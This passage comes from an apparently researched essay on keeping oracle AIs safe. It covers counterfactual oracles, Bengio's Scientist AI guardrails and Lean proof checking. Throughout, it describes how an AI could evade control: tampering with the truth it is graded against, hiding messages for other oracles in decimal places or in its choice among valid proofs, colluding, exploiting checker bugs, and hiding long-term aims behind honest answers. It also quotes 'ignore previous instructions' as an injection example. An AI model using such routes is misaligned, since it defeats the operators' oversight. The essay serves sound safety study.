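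Dai answered that the risk should be much smaller if the oracle's answer sits untouched in memory until a very simple program compares it with the truth. This seems right as far as the grader is concerned, since a program that subtracts one number from another can't be persuaded and has far fewer weaknesses than a human operator. But Dai came to think the problem was harder, because an oracle could also reduce its error by changing the truth it has to match. For example, it might get a false profit figure into the company's accounts. Developers would need an AI that minimises its error while "pretending that it has no causal influence on the training label", which is the correct answer that the grader uses. Dai called this a rather unnatural kind of agent and wasn't sure that training could produce one.

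This problem gets worse when the grader has to wait ten years for an outcome, because somebody else may control the grader by then. Dai's example is an oracle that expects a hostile AI or government to take over its reward, and so gives answers that help the future owner at the expense of its present users. Questions that resolve within a week leave much less time for a takeover, but asking only those questions rules out many of the forecasts people most want.

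### When oracles read one another

Erasing one oracle's answer does little if people can read another's. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes imagine two companies that each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle answers as if nobody will see its own forecast but everybody will see the other's.

Among the 26 companies, consider the one with an unread profit of 6, and suppose two oracles forecast its profit with separate, rare erasures. When the first oracle's forecast is erased, investors still read the second's, so the first does best by forecasting 4.2 plus 0.6 times the second's forecast. The same is true for the second. If one forecasts 6, the other should forecast 7.8, to which the first should reply with 8.88. The only pair of forecasts that neither oracle would change is 10.5 and 10.5. Both oracles have followed the rules, yet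 this is the self-fulfilling prediction that erasure was meant to prevent.

Operators can cause the same problem themselves by asking a second oracle whenever an erasure hides the first one's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke tell them not to. In *Oracle paper*, an online discussion of the design, a reader asked why the oracle shouldn't assume that all its future answers will go unread too. Armstrong replied that the oracle would then be describing a very strange world. If one answer in a hundred is erased, three erasures in a row happen once in a million times, and the people who saw them would be frustrated and might behave oddly. He preferred to make erasures rarer and forbid asking again. Rubi and Johannes think operators would probably ask again anyway, perhaps in different words, because they would want an answer to every question.

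If all the oracles shared one random draw, every forecast would vanish at once and each oracle would go back to saying 6. But rival companies would have to agree to share the draw, and each oracle would have to believe that no others existed outside the agreement. An oracle that suspected there were others might hide in its answer the design of a program that would raise another oracle's grade, expecting that oracle to reason the same way and do the same for it.

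Such a message would fit most easily into the last decimal places of a forecast, where it would barely reduce the forecast's accuracy. The format therefore does matter once there are several oracles. In the experiment, whole numbers from 0 to 25 would have been enough for the unread profits, and each carries under five bits.

### Forecasts for a world that didn't happen

Even a single, honest counterfactual oracle describes a world in which nobody read its answer, which is not the world its readers are in. Heitzig (2026) argues in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* that if the outcome depends on what the reader comes to believe, the answer "describes the wrong world".

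How much this matters depends on the question. Tomorrow's rain will be the same whether or not anyone reads the forecast. For other questions, people want to know what would happen if no one read the forecast. If an oracle gives a 90% chance that a bridge will collapse, the operators close the bridge and no one is hurt. The forecast was useful even though the bridge didn't collapse. But an investor who wants to know what a company will earn after everyone has seen the forecast needs the answer 7.8, and the oracle gives 6.

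Asking an oracle for an answer that will still be true once people have read it can again leave it to choose between several answers. Heitzig describes a founder who asks how likely a startup is to succeed. Announcing 10% would make 10% true by scaring off investors, and announcing 90% would make 90% true, so an oracle that picks one decides the startup's future. Heitzig proposes a fixed rule under which the oracle instead reports the smallest set of values that exactly matches what could happen if people read the report and acted on any part of it. Under a mild assumption, and with answers restricted to ranges, this set runs from the value that would hold if the oracle said nothing to the self-fulfilling value. If investors in the company from the experiment reacted to the top of the range, the oracle would report 6 to 10.5. The rule leaves the oracle nothing to choose, but it relies on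 the oracle's own estimate of how people would react to each possible report, and proper scoring rules don't easily extend to sets.

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, keeps single forecasts but asks for one per action, such as the profit if the operators invest and the profit if they don't. Two predictors answer, and each earns its own score minus the other's. If one steers the operators towards an action whose result is easy to predict, both scores rise by the same amount, so neither predictor gains. Hudson proves that operators can then pick the action they prefer, assuming that both predictors know the true probabilities. In a toy environment, this scoring removed manipulation that a model had already learned, and did so faster than taking away the incentive. Operators get forecasts about the world they will actually live in, but they have to trust that the two predictors don't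 collude.

### What training actually produces

The proofs assume an AI that wants exactly the reward its designers wrote down. When a reader of *Oracle paper* asked why a counterfactual oracle wouldn't send an escape message every time and wait for somebody to read it, Armstrong answered that its designers give it an episodic reward. That answer works for an oracle in a mathematical model, but developers of a neural network choose how to train it and have much less control over what it ends up wanting.

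Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle trained on historical data, in which its forecasts never affected anything. "Say what would happen if nobody read this" and "say whatever will turn out to be true" get the same score on every past example. They produce different forecasts only when people start reading them, when the first gives 6 and the second gives 10.5. Random erasures help because an oracle that answered 10.5 during an erasure would lose about 20 points. Christiano stresses in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* that the draw comes after the system has answered, so any question may turn out to be a training example. A system that can't predict the draw therefore can't behave well only on the training examples.

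Like Armstrong's random tests of answers, erasures can still miss rare disasters. If one answer in a hundred is erased and one in ten thousand is dangerous, the grader will see a dangerous answer about once in a million questions, and by then people will have read about 99 other dangerous answers.

Researchers also disagree about whether training would make an oracle care only about the current question. In the comments on his post, Dai suggested that ordinary training should push this way, since sacrificing current score for later gains would lower the system's score at every step. Another participant replied that training might more easily produce an AI with longer-term aims. Such an AI could answer honestly until it saw a real chance to gain by lying, and its training scores would look perfect. Rubi and Johannes think a focus on the current question is more likely, but they know of no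 way to guarantee it or test for it.

Competition adds another pressure, which Hudson lists among the ways a predictor could come to influence outcomes without anyone training it to. Customers judge an oracle by comparing its forecast with what happens after they read it. By that standard, the counterfactual oracle, whose forecast of 6 is followed by an outcome of 7.8, looks worse than a rival whose forecast of 10.5 is exactly right, and customers may well buy the rival.

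Even a perfectly short-sighted AI might misbehave. *MONA* (2025), which trains agents to look only a short way ahead, acknowledges that such an agent could still stumble into a longer scheme if each step happened to be rewarded on its own. The paper argues that this is very unlikely in practice, because schemes that look good but turn out badly are hard to find without planning. It is reasonable to rely on that when people can check the AI's answers, but developers have good reason to limit the output as well when people can't.

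## The case for probabilities attached to sentences

Operators can also ask the question in words and receive the answer as a number. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested that an oracle could report its own probability that "yes" is correct. An engineer who asks whether a bridge can carry a 60-tonne truck learns more from 0.97 or 0.55 than from a "yes" that could mean either, and the answer still holds only about ten bits.

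They also cautioned that the oracle's "yes" must mean the same thing as ours. The same caution applies to probabilities. Suppose the oracle takes "can carry" to mean that the bridge stands until the truck has crossed. It would then count a bridge that cracks under the load and falls an hour later as a success. The oracle could answer 0.97, be right 97 times in 100 by its own reading, and still mislead the engineer.

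In most machine learning, labelled examples determine what a model's output refers to. If doctors mark X-rays "fracture" or "no fracture" and a network learns from them, its output is the probability of whatever those doctors meant by a fracture. But nobody can label the questions people most want an oracle to answer, because nobody knows the answers.

The Scientist AI is an attempt to fix the meaning through language instead. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is developing it at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in Montreal. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes its core component, the Predictor, which takes a statement y and some context x and returns Q(y | x), an estimate of the probability that y is true given x.

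### Separating what is true from what people say

Every statement names a variable that equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" is a statement. "Hello!" isn't, because it can't be true or false, but "Yoshua uttered Hello!" is.

Much of what people write is false, so the design sorts the training data before the Predictor is trained on it, a step called contextualization. Direct measurements, proven theorems and the outputs of executed programs go in as facts. Nearly everything else goes in as a communication act, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time and place. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards becomes a record that the claim appeared on its website in 2025, which is true whether or not the claim is. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026),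 in *The Scientist AI*, point out that an internet flooded with "the Earth is flat" would teach such a system more about the people who say so, without necessarily making it agree with them.

For most subjects, the data contain only communication acts. Training therefore includes a further rule that whenever a record reports that somebody asserted x, the system must consider x itself as part of the explanation and give it a probability, though it doesn't have to accept x.

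Suppose a manufacturer says that its battery lasts ten years, and the Predictor starts at even odds that the claim is true. If the manufacturer would say this 90% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false, the odds rise to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 0.6. An independent laboratory then reports the same thing. If it would do so 80% of the time when the claim is true and 10% of the time when it is false, the odds become 12 to 1, a probability of about 0.92. If a thousand websites then copy the manufacturer's claim, and would have copied it whether or not it was true, the probability should stay at 0.92.

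The Predictor's target is this kind of calculation carried out over all the data at once:

P_n(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D_n)

D_n is the set of n tagged records. P₀ is the prior, the probabilities assigned before seeing any data, and it favours causal explanations with short descriptions. Updating P₀ on D_n gives the Bayesian posterior, P_n. Computing P_n exactly is infeasible, so a neural network learns to approximate it. Bengio and colleagues use "honest" to mean that the network reports this estimate regardless of the answer's consequences. An honest answer can still be wrong if the data are poor.

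### From a question to a released number

Suppose the engineer asks about the statement "this bridge can carry a 60-tonne truck", and supplies an inspector's report that the cables are sound. The report goes into the context as a communication act. A component called the Explainer then proposes hidden statements that bear on the question, such as "the cables are corroded", and the Predictor estimates the probability of each. If it gives corrosion a probability of 0.2, and thinks the bridge would hold with probability 0.5 if corroded and 0.95 if not, the answer is

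0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.86

Before the engineer sees 0.86, the code around the Predictor, called the scaffold, runs a safety check. It asks the same Predictor how likely some harm H is if it releases the number, and how likely H is if it releases nothing. H might be "the bridge collapses within a year". The guardrail compares the two on the log-odds scale, where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)):

excess harm = logit Q(H | release 0.86) − logit Q(H | release nothing)

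If the excess reaches a threshold α, the engineer gets a "no prediction" symbol instead of the number. Suppose releasing 0.86 might lead the city to allow heavy trucks, raising the risk of collapse from 1% to 3%. The excess is 1.12, so a guardrail with α set at 0.5 withholds the number. If the city only wants the figure for its records, and releasing it would raise the risk from 1% to 1.2%, the excess is 0.18 and the engineer sees 0.86.

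An α of 0.5 lets one answer raise a 1% risk to about 1.6%. Bengio told 80,000 Hours in a 2026 interview that society should choose the threshold, depending on the kind of harm. Nobody has to define the harm mathematically, because H is a sentence. If the sentence is ambiguous, the Predictor should take its more dangerous readings into account, which makes the guardrail more likely to withhold an answer.

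Silence is not always the safe option, though the rule treats it as one. A town that asks whether its levee will survive the night may be worse off with no answer, and Bengio and colleagues say such cases need separate analysis.

Small risks can also add up. If each of ten answers raises the log-odds by 0.4, each passes the check, but together they could raise a 1% risk to about 36%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit on the risk from all answers combined, and suggest operators could enforce it with a risk budget. But for their safety argument to work, they must assume, separately from its central theorem, that even a perfectly honest Predictor would stay within the limit.

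The system may also return the Explainer's statements in words. This would help the engineer, who could check the cables. But a 300-word explanation can carry far more information than a three-figure probability. An operator who chose the Scientist AI for its narrow output would have to turn this feature off.

### Safety from training

The Predictor's designers don't rely on narrow output for safety. They note that its numbers could, in principle, be used to reproduce an ordinary language model's text. A program would give the Predictor the opening of a sentence, get the probability of each possible next word, choose one, and repeat. A few hundred rounds would produce an essay, even though the Predictor had output only probabilities.

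The proposal relies on "consequence-invariant training", in which the training process may not reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of what its answers would cause in the world. The Predictor learns only to explain a fixed set of past records. The counterfactual oracle, by contrast, earns its reward from future events, although only when nobody has read its answer. Bengio argued in the interview that an oracle rewarded for accurate forecasts in general might try to make the world easier to predict, in the worst case by getting people killed.

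The rule also forbids developers from choosing between two saved versions of the network by comparing how well their forecasts turned out after release. Developers may use those outcomes only as ordinary data for a later training run. Customers may still buy whichever predictor had the best record.

Bengio and colleagues also express the requirement as a symmetry. If two futures follow from the same past and are equally likely under the prior, training must treat a Predictor that favours one the same as a mirror-image Predictor that favours the other. In their example, a point moves one step left or right at a time, and the Predictor's output, between 1/4 and 3/4, sets the chance of a step to the right. A Predictor could move the point to +10 by outputting 3/4 whenever it was below 10 and 1/4 whenever it was above. A Predictor with the required symmetry couldn't do this, because it must match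 any push to the right at +5 with an equal push to the left at −5. It could still hold the point at 0 by pushing inwards from both sides, since that pattern is its own mirror image. How much the symmetry protects against a harmful outcome therefore depends on whether that outcome has equally likely counterparts, which the paper doesn't analyse for real harms.

### How unlikely is a dangerous Predictor?

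A network on its way to the honest target might still become dangerous by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, even with the guardrail in place, would raise the risk of the chosen harm beyond the overall limit. They prove that at every step of training

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Randomly initialised networks are grouped by how well they fit the training target. R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share.

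Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, used the game of Go to explain why R should be tiny. If only one move in a hundred is good, and a player must make a hundred good moves in a row, random play succeeds with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. But a tiny R isn't enough. Trained Go programs win easily because their training rewards winning, which makes C enormous. The Scientist AI is safe only if C stays small, which the theorem assumes rather than proves. Bengio and colleagues argue that this assumption is plausible because nothing in the training signal points towards harm.

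Their illustration of R is also open to question. They imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that has to wrongly approve 100 critical messages to each of 100 users before the harm occurs. If 1% of Predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, only one Predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all. Bengio and colleagues say the theorem doesn't assume independence, and it is hard to see why the errors would be independent. A Predictor that underestimates every harm that builds up slowly could make all 10,000 errors for that one reason. If one random network in a thousand had this flaw, R would be at least one in a thousand. They acknowledge that dangerous Predictors might not be rare if harmful errors barely affect the training score.

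Even if both numbers are small, the theorem covers only danger that comes from the Predictor itself. It doesn't cover a person who uses accurate answers to plan an attack, or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. If the records contain no sign that a drug damages the liver, even a perfect posterior will miss the danger, and so will the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues also assume that nobody has picked the data to steer the result, and they leave the interaction of several Predictors to future work. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

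### Whether the sentence keeps its meaning

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the Predictor interprets statements as people do. The verified facts come largely from mathematics, software and scientific measurement, while many of the questions will be about people. Bengio and colleagues expect words to keep their meaning across these subjects because the same words occur in so many records, including translations, measurements and contradictory claims. A Predictor that misinterpreted the words should explain those records less well.

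Some related evidence suggests that predicting text can teach a network to track whether statements are true. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes a toy world in which every subject has one correct attribute. Each training example contains two subject–attribute pairs, and the second attribute is easier to predict when the example is true. A model can therefore improve its predictions by working out early whether the example is true. But every subject in the toy world has a definite right answer, while the hard cases for the Scientist AI are those where nobody can supply a right answer.

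In his 2025 talk, Bengio said this part of the plan might prove difficult, and that he couldn't completely rule out that the meaning of a statement would drift. He suggested checking the Predictor's interpretations against those of a normal language model. Bengio and colleagues propose further tests, such as rewording or translating a statement to see whether its probability stays the same.

These tests would miss a consistent misreading. Suppose the Predictor takes "the bridge is safe" to mean "the inspectors consider the bridge safe". Its answers would agree across every paraphrase and in every language. The paper's proposal to compare factual statements with matching communication acts could expose this error, since the two sentences would always get the same probability. But testers have to think of a misreading before they can write the comparison. The best test cases are those where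 the sentence is true under either the intended meaning or the likely misreading but not both, such as bridges that passed inspection and then fell.

Even if the meaning holds, Bengio claims only one-sided honesty. He argues that, with enough data and computing power, people can trust the Predictor when it is highly confident, but it may not report everything it has learned. He considers this sufficient for a guardrail, because operators can refuse any action unless the Predictor is confident that it is safe. It is less satisfactory for research, where the Predictor may give a probability of 0.5 despite having learned more, just as Armstrong's "undetermined" could leave out information.

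### No published tests yet

As of December 2026, no experiments on a Scientist AI appear to have been published. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio described two that LawZero plans. One would train models with fewer than 10 billion weights from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. The other would take a large existing model, train it further on tagged data, and check whether it becomes less deceptive as training continues. The second experiment is much cheaper, but the mathematical guarantee applies only to models trained from scratch.

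The team has already found a problem with the second plan. Most of the open models it tried did worse on standard benchmarks after a little further training on any data, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to those benchmarks. A drop in scores therefore wouldn't show that the Scientist AI's training had made a model less capable.

Researchers could also test the safety bound by training many networks and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar training scores. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but a search that found none wouldn't prove it, because it might have missed them.

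### Turning a predictor into an agent

A program that only grades chess moves becomes a chess player once somebody plays the moves it grades highest. Similarly, a company could ask the Predictor for the probability that sales will double under each of a thousand plans, then carry out the plan with the highest probability. The system as a whole would be pursuing a goal, even though the Predictor only gave probabilities.

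Bengio replied in 2025 that operators control this kind of agency, because they can avoid it by asking only factual questions and never what an agent would do. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest building this restriction into the public version, which would refuse to say what an expert chemist would do in the user's position. But "sales will double if the price falls by a tenth" is a factual statement and doesn't ask what any agent would do. A user could test one such statement after another, and only the harm check could stop them.

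By 2026 Bengio had embraced the idea, telling 80,000 Hours that LawZero intends to build an agent by asking the Predictor which actions would achieve a user's goal safely. But a search for effective plans could also find harmful ones that the guardrail mistakenly approves. If the guardrail approves one harmful plan in 10,000, a search through a million harmful plans will find about a hundred that pass.

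Bengio agrees that no guardrail can withstand a determined opponent. He proposes using one network both to choose actions and to estimate their harm, and training it to avoid areas where those estimates are uncertain. This should help with mistakes that show up as uncertainty in the estimates, but it does less about confident mistakes. The published theorem also doesn't cover agents built on the Predictor.

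### Answers that affect the outcome

When a forecast can influence events, the Scientist AI handles it differently from the counterfactual oracle. The scaffold queries the Predictor about what would happen if a particular number were released, and looks for a number that would still be correct after its release. In the experiment with 26 fictional companies, this rule would pick 10.5, the self-fulfilling forecast that the counterfactual oracle avoids, for the company that would earn 6 if nobody read a forecast.

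The system would change the company's profit by giving that figure. Bengio replies that the Predictor doesn't choose which future to bring about. If several numbers would each be self-fulfilling, the scaffold chooses between them by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the least predicted harm. People can at least dispute such a rule, though whoever writes it gains some influence over events.

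The method depends on accurate answers to questions like "what if you were to output this number?" Fornasiere and colleagues call getting such answers an open problem. Bengio and colleagues propose creating small situations in which a forecast affects its own outcome and adding the results to the training data. That might teach the Predictor how forecasts affect outcomes in simple cases, but predicting a forecast's effect on a national election or a stock market would be much harder.

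### Who sorts the facts?

All of this depends on sorting claims from facts. Bengio and colleagues have specified what that step must achieve but haven't yet built a complete system for it. Some cases are easy, since a program's output is a fact and a tweet is a communication act. A thermometer reading is harder, because if the thermometer was broken, "the water was at 40 degrees" may be false even though "the thermometer showed 40 degrees" is true.

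Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a small percentage of errors in the verified facts shouldn't make much difference. He said the facts are there mainly to teach the Predictor the form of a factual statement, so that people can later use it to ask about other subjects. If what the Predictor learns doesn't carry over from mathematics to psychology, he expects it to give probabilities far from 0 and 1, which would be a fairly safe failure. But a network that has learned a subject badly may instead be confidently wrong about it. The argument that the Predictor will be cautious assumes that training has already brought it close to the Bayesian posterior.

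Tags may also protect the Predictor from some attacks. If a web page contains the words "ignore previous instructions", the Predictor receives only a record that somebody wrote them. An attacker would do better to target the sorting step, because the Predictor doesn't consider other explanations for a lie that enters the data as a fact.

There is far too much text for people to sort by hand. The interviewer suggested that existing language models could label the sources and pick out an initial set of facts, with some human oversight, and Bengio said that this was the plan. Those models would then help decide what the Predictor takes as given, although Bengio wants to replace them because he doesn't trust them to be honest. Developers could rely less on these models by accepting as facts only what a simple program can verify, such as formal proofs and the outputs of code. But the Predictor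 would then have to learn what a factual statement is from an even narrower range of subjects.

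## The case for proofs and fixed fields that a program can check

Developers can accept only those answers from an AI that a simple program can verify, a rule they might also apply to its training data. Supporters of formal checking want the program to check every answer first, so that people see only the ones that pass. The program checks a proof the same way whether a hostile AI or a student wrote it.

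The approach suits problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, splitting a number with hundreds of digits into its prime factors can be extremely hard, but a computer can multiply proposed factors in a fraction of a second, and it doesn't matter who proposed them or why.

### How a checker accepts a proof

Mathematical proofs written in a formal language can work the same way. The best-known system for this is Lean, a programming language with a proof checker. A textbook proof skips steps that a trained reader can fill in, but a Lean proof must derive the theorem from the axioms using only a fixed set of rules. A core program called the kernel checks each step. If a proof has established A and that A implies B, it may add B. If it adds a statement C that no rule produces, the kernel rejects the whole proof.

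The kernel checks only the finished proof, so nobody has to trust the program that found it, however complicated that program is.

An untrusted author could still cheat by proving an easier theorem or by adding the conclusion as an extra axiom. Comparator, a tool for Lean, guards against both. The operators write the theorem in one file, and the AI supplies a proof in another. Comparator accepts the proof only if it proves the operators' exact statement, uses only permitted axioms, and passes the kernel's check.

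A program can check proofs reliably, although people sometimes argue that Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes this impossible. The theorem is that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic contains statements that can be neither proved nor disproved within it. A program searching for a proof might therefore search forever. A checker is given a proof, so it only has to go through the steps and reject the proof if they don't lead to the claimed conclusion.

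Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, proposed a research programme for mathematical oracles. They started from computer algebra systems, such as Mathematica and Maple, which solve equations and simplify formulas. These programs are useful but sometimes wrong. Asked for the integral of xⁿ, one gives

xⁿ⁺¹ / (n + 1)

which is meaningless when n is −1, where the correct answer is ln x. Sarma and Hay worried that a more capable AI could exploit such errors to give its users answers that are wrong and hard to verify.

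They suggested joining algebra systems to theorem provers, which are much more rigorous but weak at routine algebra. In one of their examples, neither the prover Isabelle nor the algebra system Maple could have proved alone that n⁵ ≤ 5ⁿ for every whole number n from 5 upwards. Isabelle sets up a proof by induction, which requires showing that if the claim holds for x, it also holds for x + 1. Maple then expands (x + 1)⁵ into six terms that Isabelle can work with.

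The combined system is only as reliable as the prover's grounds for accepting the expansion. In one design, the algebra system runs inside the prover, which proves every simplification correct. This is laborious, because existing algebra systems represent hundreds of years of human work. Sarma and Hay also discuss an easier option, in which the prover accepts the algebra system's results but flags those steps and gives each a rough level of confidence. The flags help with honest mistakes, but an AI trying to mislead people would use the weakest algorithm in its argument, so operators who distrust the AI need the first design.

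### Theorems that nobody has understood

In October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of proofs by an internal AI model. One proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. She could not read the paper without an AI's help and described its central construction as "some alien craziness". According to Aaronson, humans appeared to understand almost none of the proofs in the collection yet. But the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture came with a Lean proof, so people had good reason to accept the theorem before they understood the argument.

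The same thing happened in November. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) describes how OpenAI resolved two problems that Kalai had once set for large online collaborations. It disproved one of them, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which says that the number of edges needed to get from one corner of a high-dimensional solid to another never grows faster than a polynomial in the dimension and the number of faces. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, accepted the result without looking at the proof, because it had a Lean certificate. Checking an example by computer would have been hopeless, since the smallest solid in the construction has 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions, according to an AI's estimate that Huiberts cites.

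These cases are the best evidence for proof-only output. Experts learned something important from a system whose reasoning they couldn't follow, without having to believe anything it said in its own favour. If OpenAI had confined the model and deleted every word it wrote, the experts would still have learned that the Unique Games Conjecture is true from a message that the checker had accepted a proof of it.

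About 45% of the 722 papers in the October release of OpenAI's math collection came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean. OpenAI has since retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had a Lean version. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026), a catalogue of the results in computer science and related fields, repeats OpenAI's warning that some of the results without formal proofs "could have issues".

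### Checking that the statement says what people meant

A checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it does. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, demonstrated this with a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture. The conjecture says that for every even number n greater than 2 there are primes p and q with

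p + q = n

Karazoupis replaced this equation with a condition that amounts to

(p + q) − n = 0

The two conditions look equivalent but differ in Lean, where subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 6 − 20 is 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the second condition for every even n from 6 upwards, which makes the "proof" trivial. All six kernel checks in Comparator's online version accepted it. Karazoupis then tested 999,998 even numbers and found that 3 + 3 gave the correct total for only one of them.

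The checkers all worked correctly, since the statement they received was true. An operator could have caught the trick by trying n = 20. This kind of test works well for arithmetic but is much harder to apply to a statement about infinite-dimensional spaces, where there may be no simple example to try.

Operators can write the formal statement before the AI sees the problem, so that the AI can't choose a wording convenient to itself. The operators still have to get the statement right, but it is usually much shorter than the proof, and they can reuse definitions that mathematicians have already examined.

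Operators should also ignore whatever the AI writes around the proof, because the checker hasn't verified it. In December 2026, OpenAI published a Lean proof that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false. It shows that there is at least one "exotic" four-dimensional sphere, a space with the same overall shape as the ordinary one but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the six accompanying papers also claim that infinitely many such spheres exist, which the Lean proof doesn't cover. The Lean proof also takes a different route from the main paper, so it settles the conjecture without verifying that paper's argument.

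Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found a similar mismatch between the formal and written versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They distinguish two tasks. In the easier one, people have already translated the theorem correctly, and the AI only has to produce some proof that Lean accepts. In the harder one, the AI has to translate an entire text, including its definitions and arguments, without changing its meaning. They prove that no algorithm can, in general, resolve the ambiguities of mathematical prose.

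An operator who only wants to know whether a theorem is true needs only the easier task. The harder task matters to people who want to learn from the explanation, and a Lean certificate may mislead them if they assume it covers the prose.

Outside mathematics, it is usually harder to write down what people want. Suppose operators ask for a program that sorts a list, and require a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would meet this requirement. The operators can fix this by also requiring the output to contain the same items as the input. Nobody knows how to write an equally complete requirement for a safe drug. At most, the AI could prove something about a mathematical model of the body, and people would have to decide whether the model was good enough.

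### Bugs in the checker

A capable AI might also look for a mistake in the checker itself. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. The disproof was wrong, but it exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel, which accepted it. The same bug could be used to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows.

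Nanoda, an independent checker for Lean proofs, accepted the proof too. de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's kernel and Nanoda had unrelated bugs. The kernel failed to inspect a certain expression, and in that place the proof used an expression that a week-old version of Nanoda wrongly allowed. Nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug, and Lean's developers issued a fix within an hour of receiving a report. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI had seen the earlier report about Nanoda.

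De Moura, Lean's creator, argues that independent checking still works, because an attacker needed two separate bugs and Nanoda's current version would have rejected the proof. Two days earlier, Paulson (2026), a critic of Lean, had written in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Both can be right, because a second checker makes an attack harder, but its record so far is poor evidence that it would stop an AI looking for a pair of matching bugs. Operators should at least keep every checker up to date and not tell the AI which ones they use.

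A proof file can be dangerous before anyone examines its logic. According to the reference manual for Lean, one of its checking tools reads compiled files without first validating their format, so an attacker could exploit the tool with a malformed file. Babcock and colleagues raised a similar risk about images, which could contain attacks on the software that displays them. A checker for a hostile AI's proofs therefore needs its own container, and operators should accept proofs only in a simple format.

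### Choosing among 1,024 valid proofs

A correct proof can also carry a message. Suppose the checker would accept exactly 1,024 proofs of a theorem within the operators' length limit. If the AI may submit any of them, its choice carries 10 bits. Real proofs usually leave far more freedom, because an author can rename a variable, swap two independent steps or add a step that does nothing. With 1,800 such two-way choices, a proof could encode the 300-word essay that a proof-only rule was meant to exclude.

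In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano (2010) tried to remove this freedom by having the operators receive the first valid proof in a fixed order, with shorter proofs before longer ones and proofs of the same length in alphabetical order. Only one of the 1,024 proofs is first, so the choice would carry no bits and the AI would have no influence over which proof people saw.

But somebody has to know which proof is first. If proofs are strings of ones and zeros, a program could try all of the roughly one billion strings of up to 29 digits, but not the roughly 10³⁰ strings of up to 99 digits. And if a program could try every string up to the first valid proof, it would find the proof itself, so the operators wouldn't need the AI.

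Christiano's solution was to use the AI to find the first proof, one bit at a time. The AI submits a proof to a filter, which checks it and reports to the operators only whether it was valid and had the form they asked for. The filter always reports after exactly ten minutes, so that the AI can't send a message through how long it takes to answer. The operators first ask for a proof of length 1, then length 2, and so on until they get a "yes". They then ask for a proof of that length that begins with 0, and continue digit by digit. This takes about two questions per digit.

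Each question goes to a new AI, which is rewarded for a "yes" and severely punished for a "no". The AI can't fake a "yes", because the filter checks for a valid proof. It can lie only by withholding a proof it has found, which means answering "no" and being punished.

Suppose the 700th of the 1,024 proofs contains a message that would help an AI escape. The operators would end up with that proof only if some of the AIs withheld earlier ones and accepted the punishment. AIs that each care only about their own reward would not do this. Critics replied in the comments that the AIs might coordinate without communicating, like Armstrong and O'Rourke's two oracles. One pointed out that an AI might commit to such a plan before it knew whether it would have to make the sacrifice.

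Christiano at first defended the incentives, but later added a note to the post saying that the scheme "doesn't work at all". The note is right that the scheme can't guarantee the first proof, since the filter doesn't force an AI to reveal what it has found. If the AIs coordinate, the operators still receive a valid proof, but the AIs have selected it, and their choice can again carry the 10 bits. The low-bandwidth oracle has the same weakness, because it is safe over many questions only if the AI cares about just one question at a time.

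A faster version in the same post uses random constraints, each satisfied by about half of all possible proofs. Ten of them would leave about one of the 1,024 proofs, giving the AI almost no choice. Christiano estimated that about 80 questions would be enough for a proof a trillion symbols long. But the operators wouldn't normally know how many proofs there were, so they would have to add constraints until the AIs could no longer answer. An AI could pretend to reach that point early.

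Operators can avoid these problems by asking questions that have only one valid answer. If they ask for the prime factors of 8,051 in ascending order, the only correct answer is 83 and 97, which a short program can confirm. The AI can give that answer or fail to, but it can't use a correct answer to say anything else. For theorems, operators can often get the same protection by deleting the proof and releasing only the checker's verdict.

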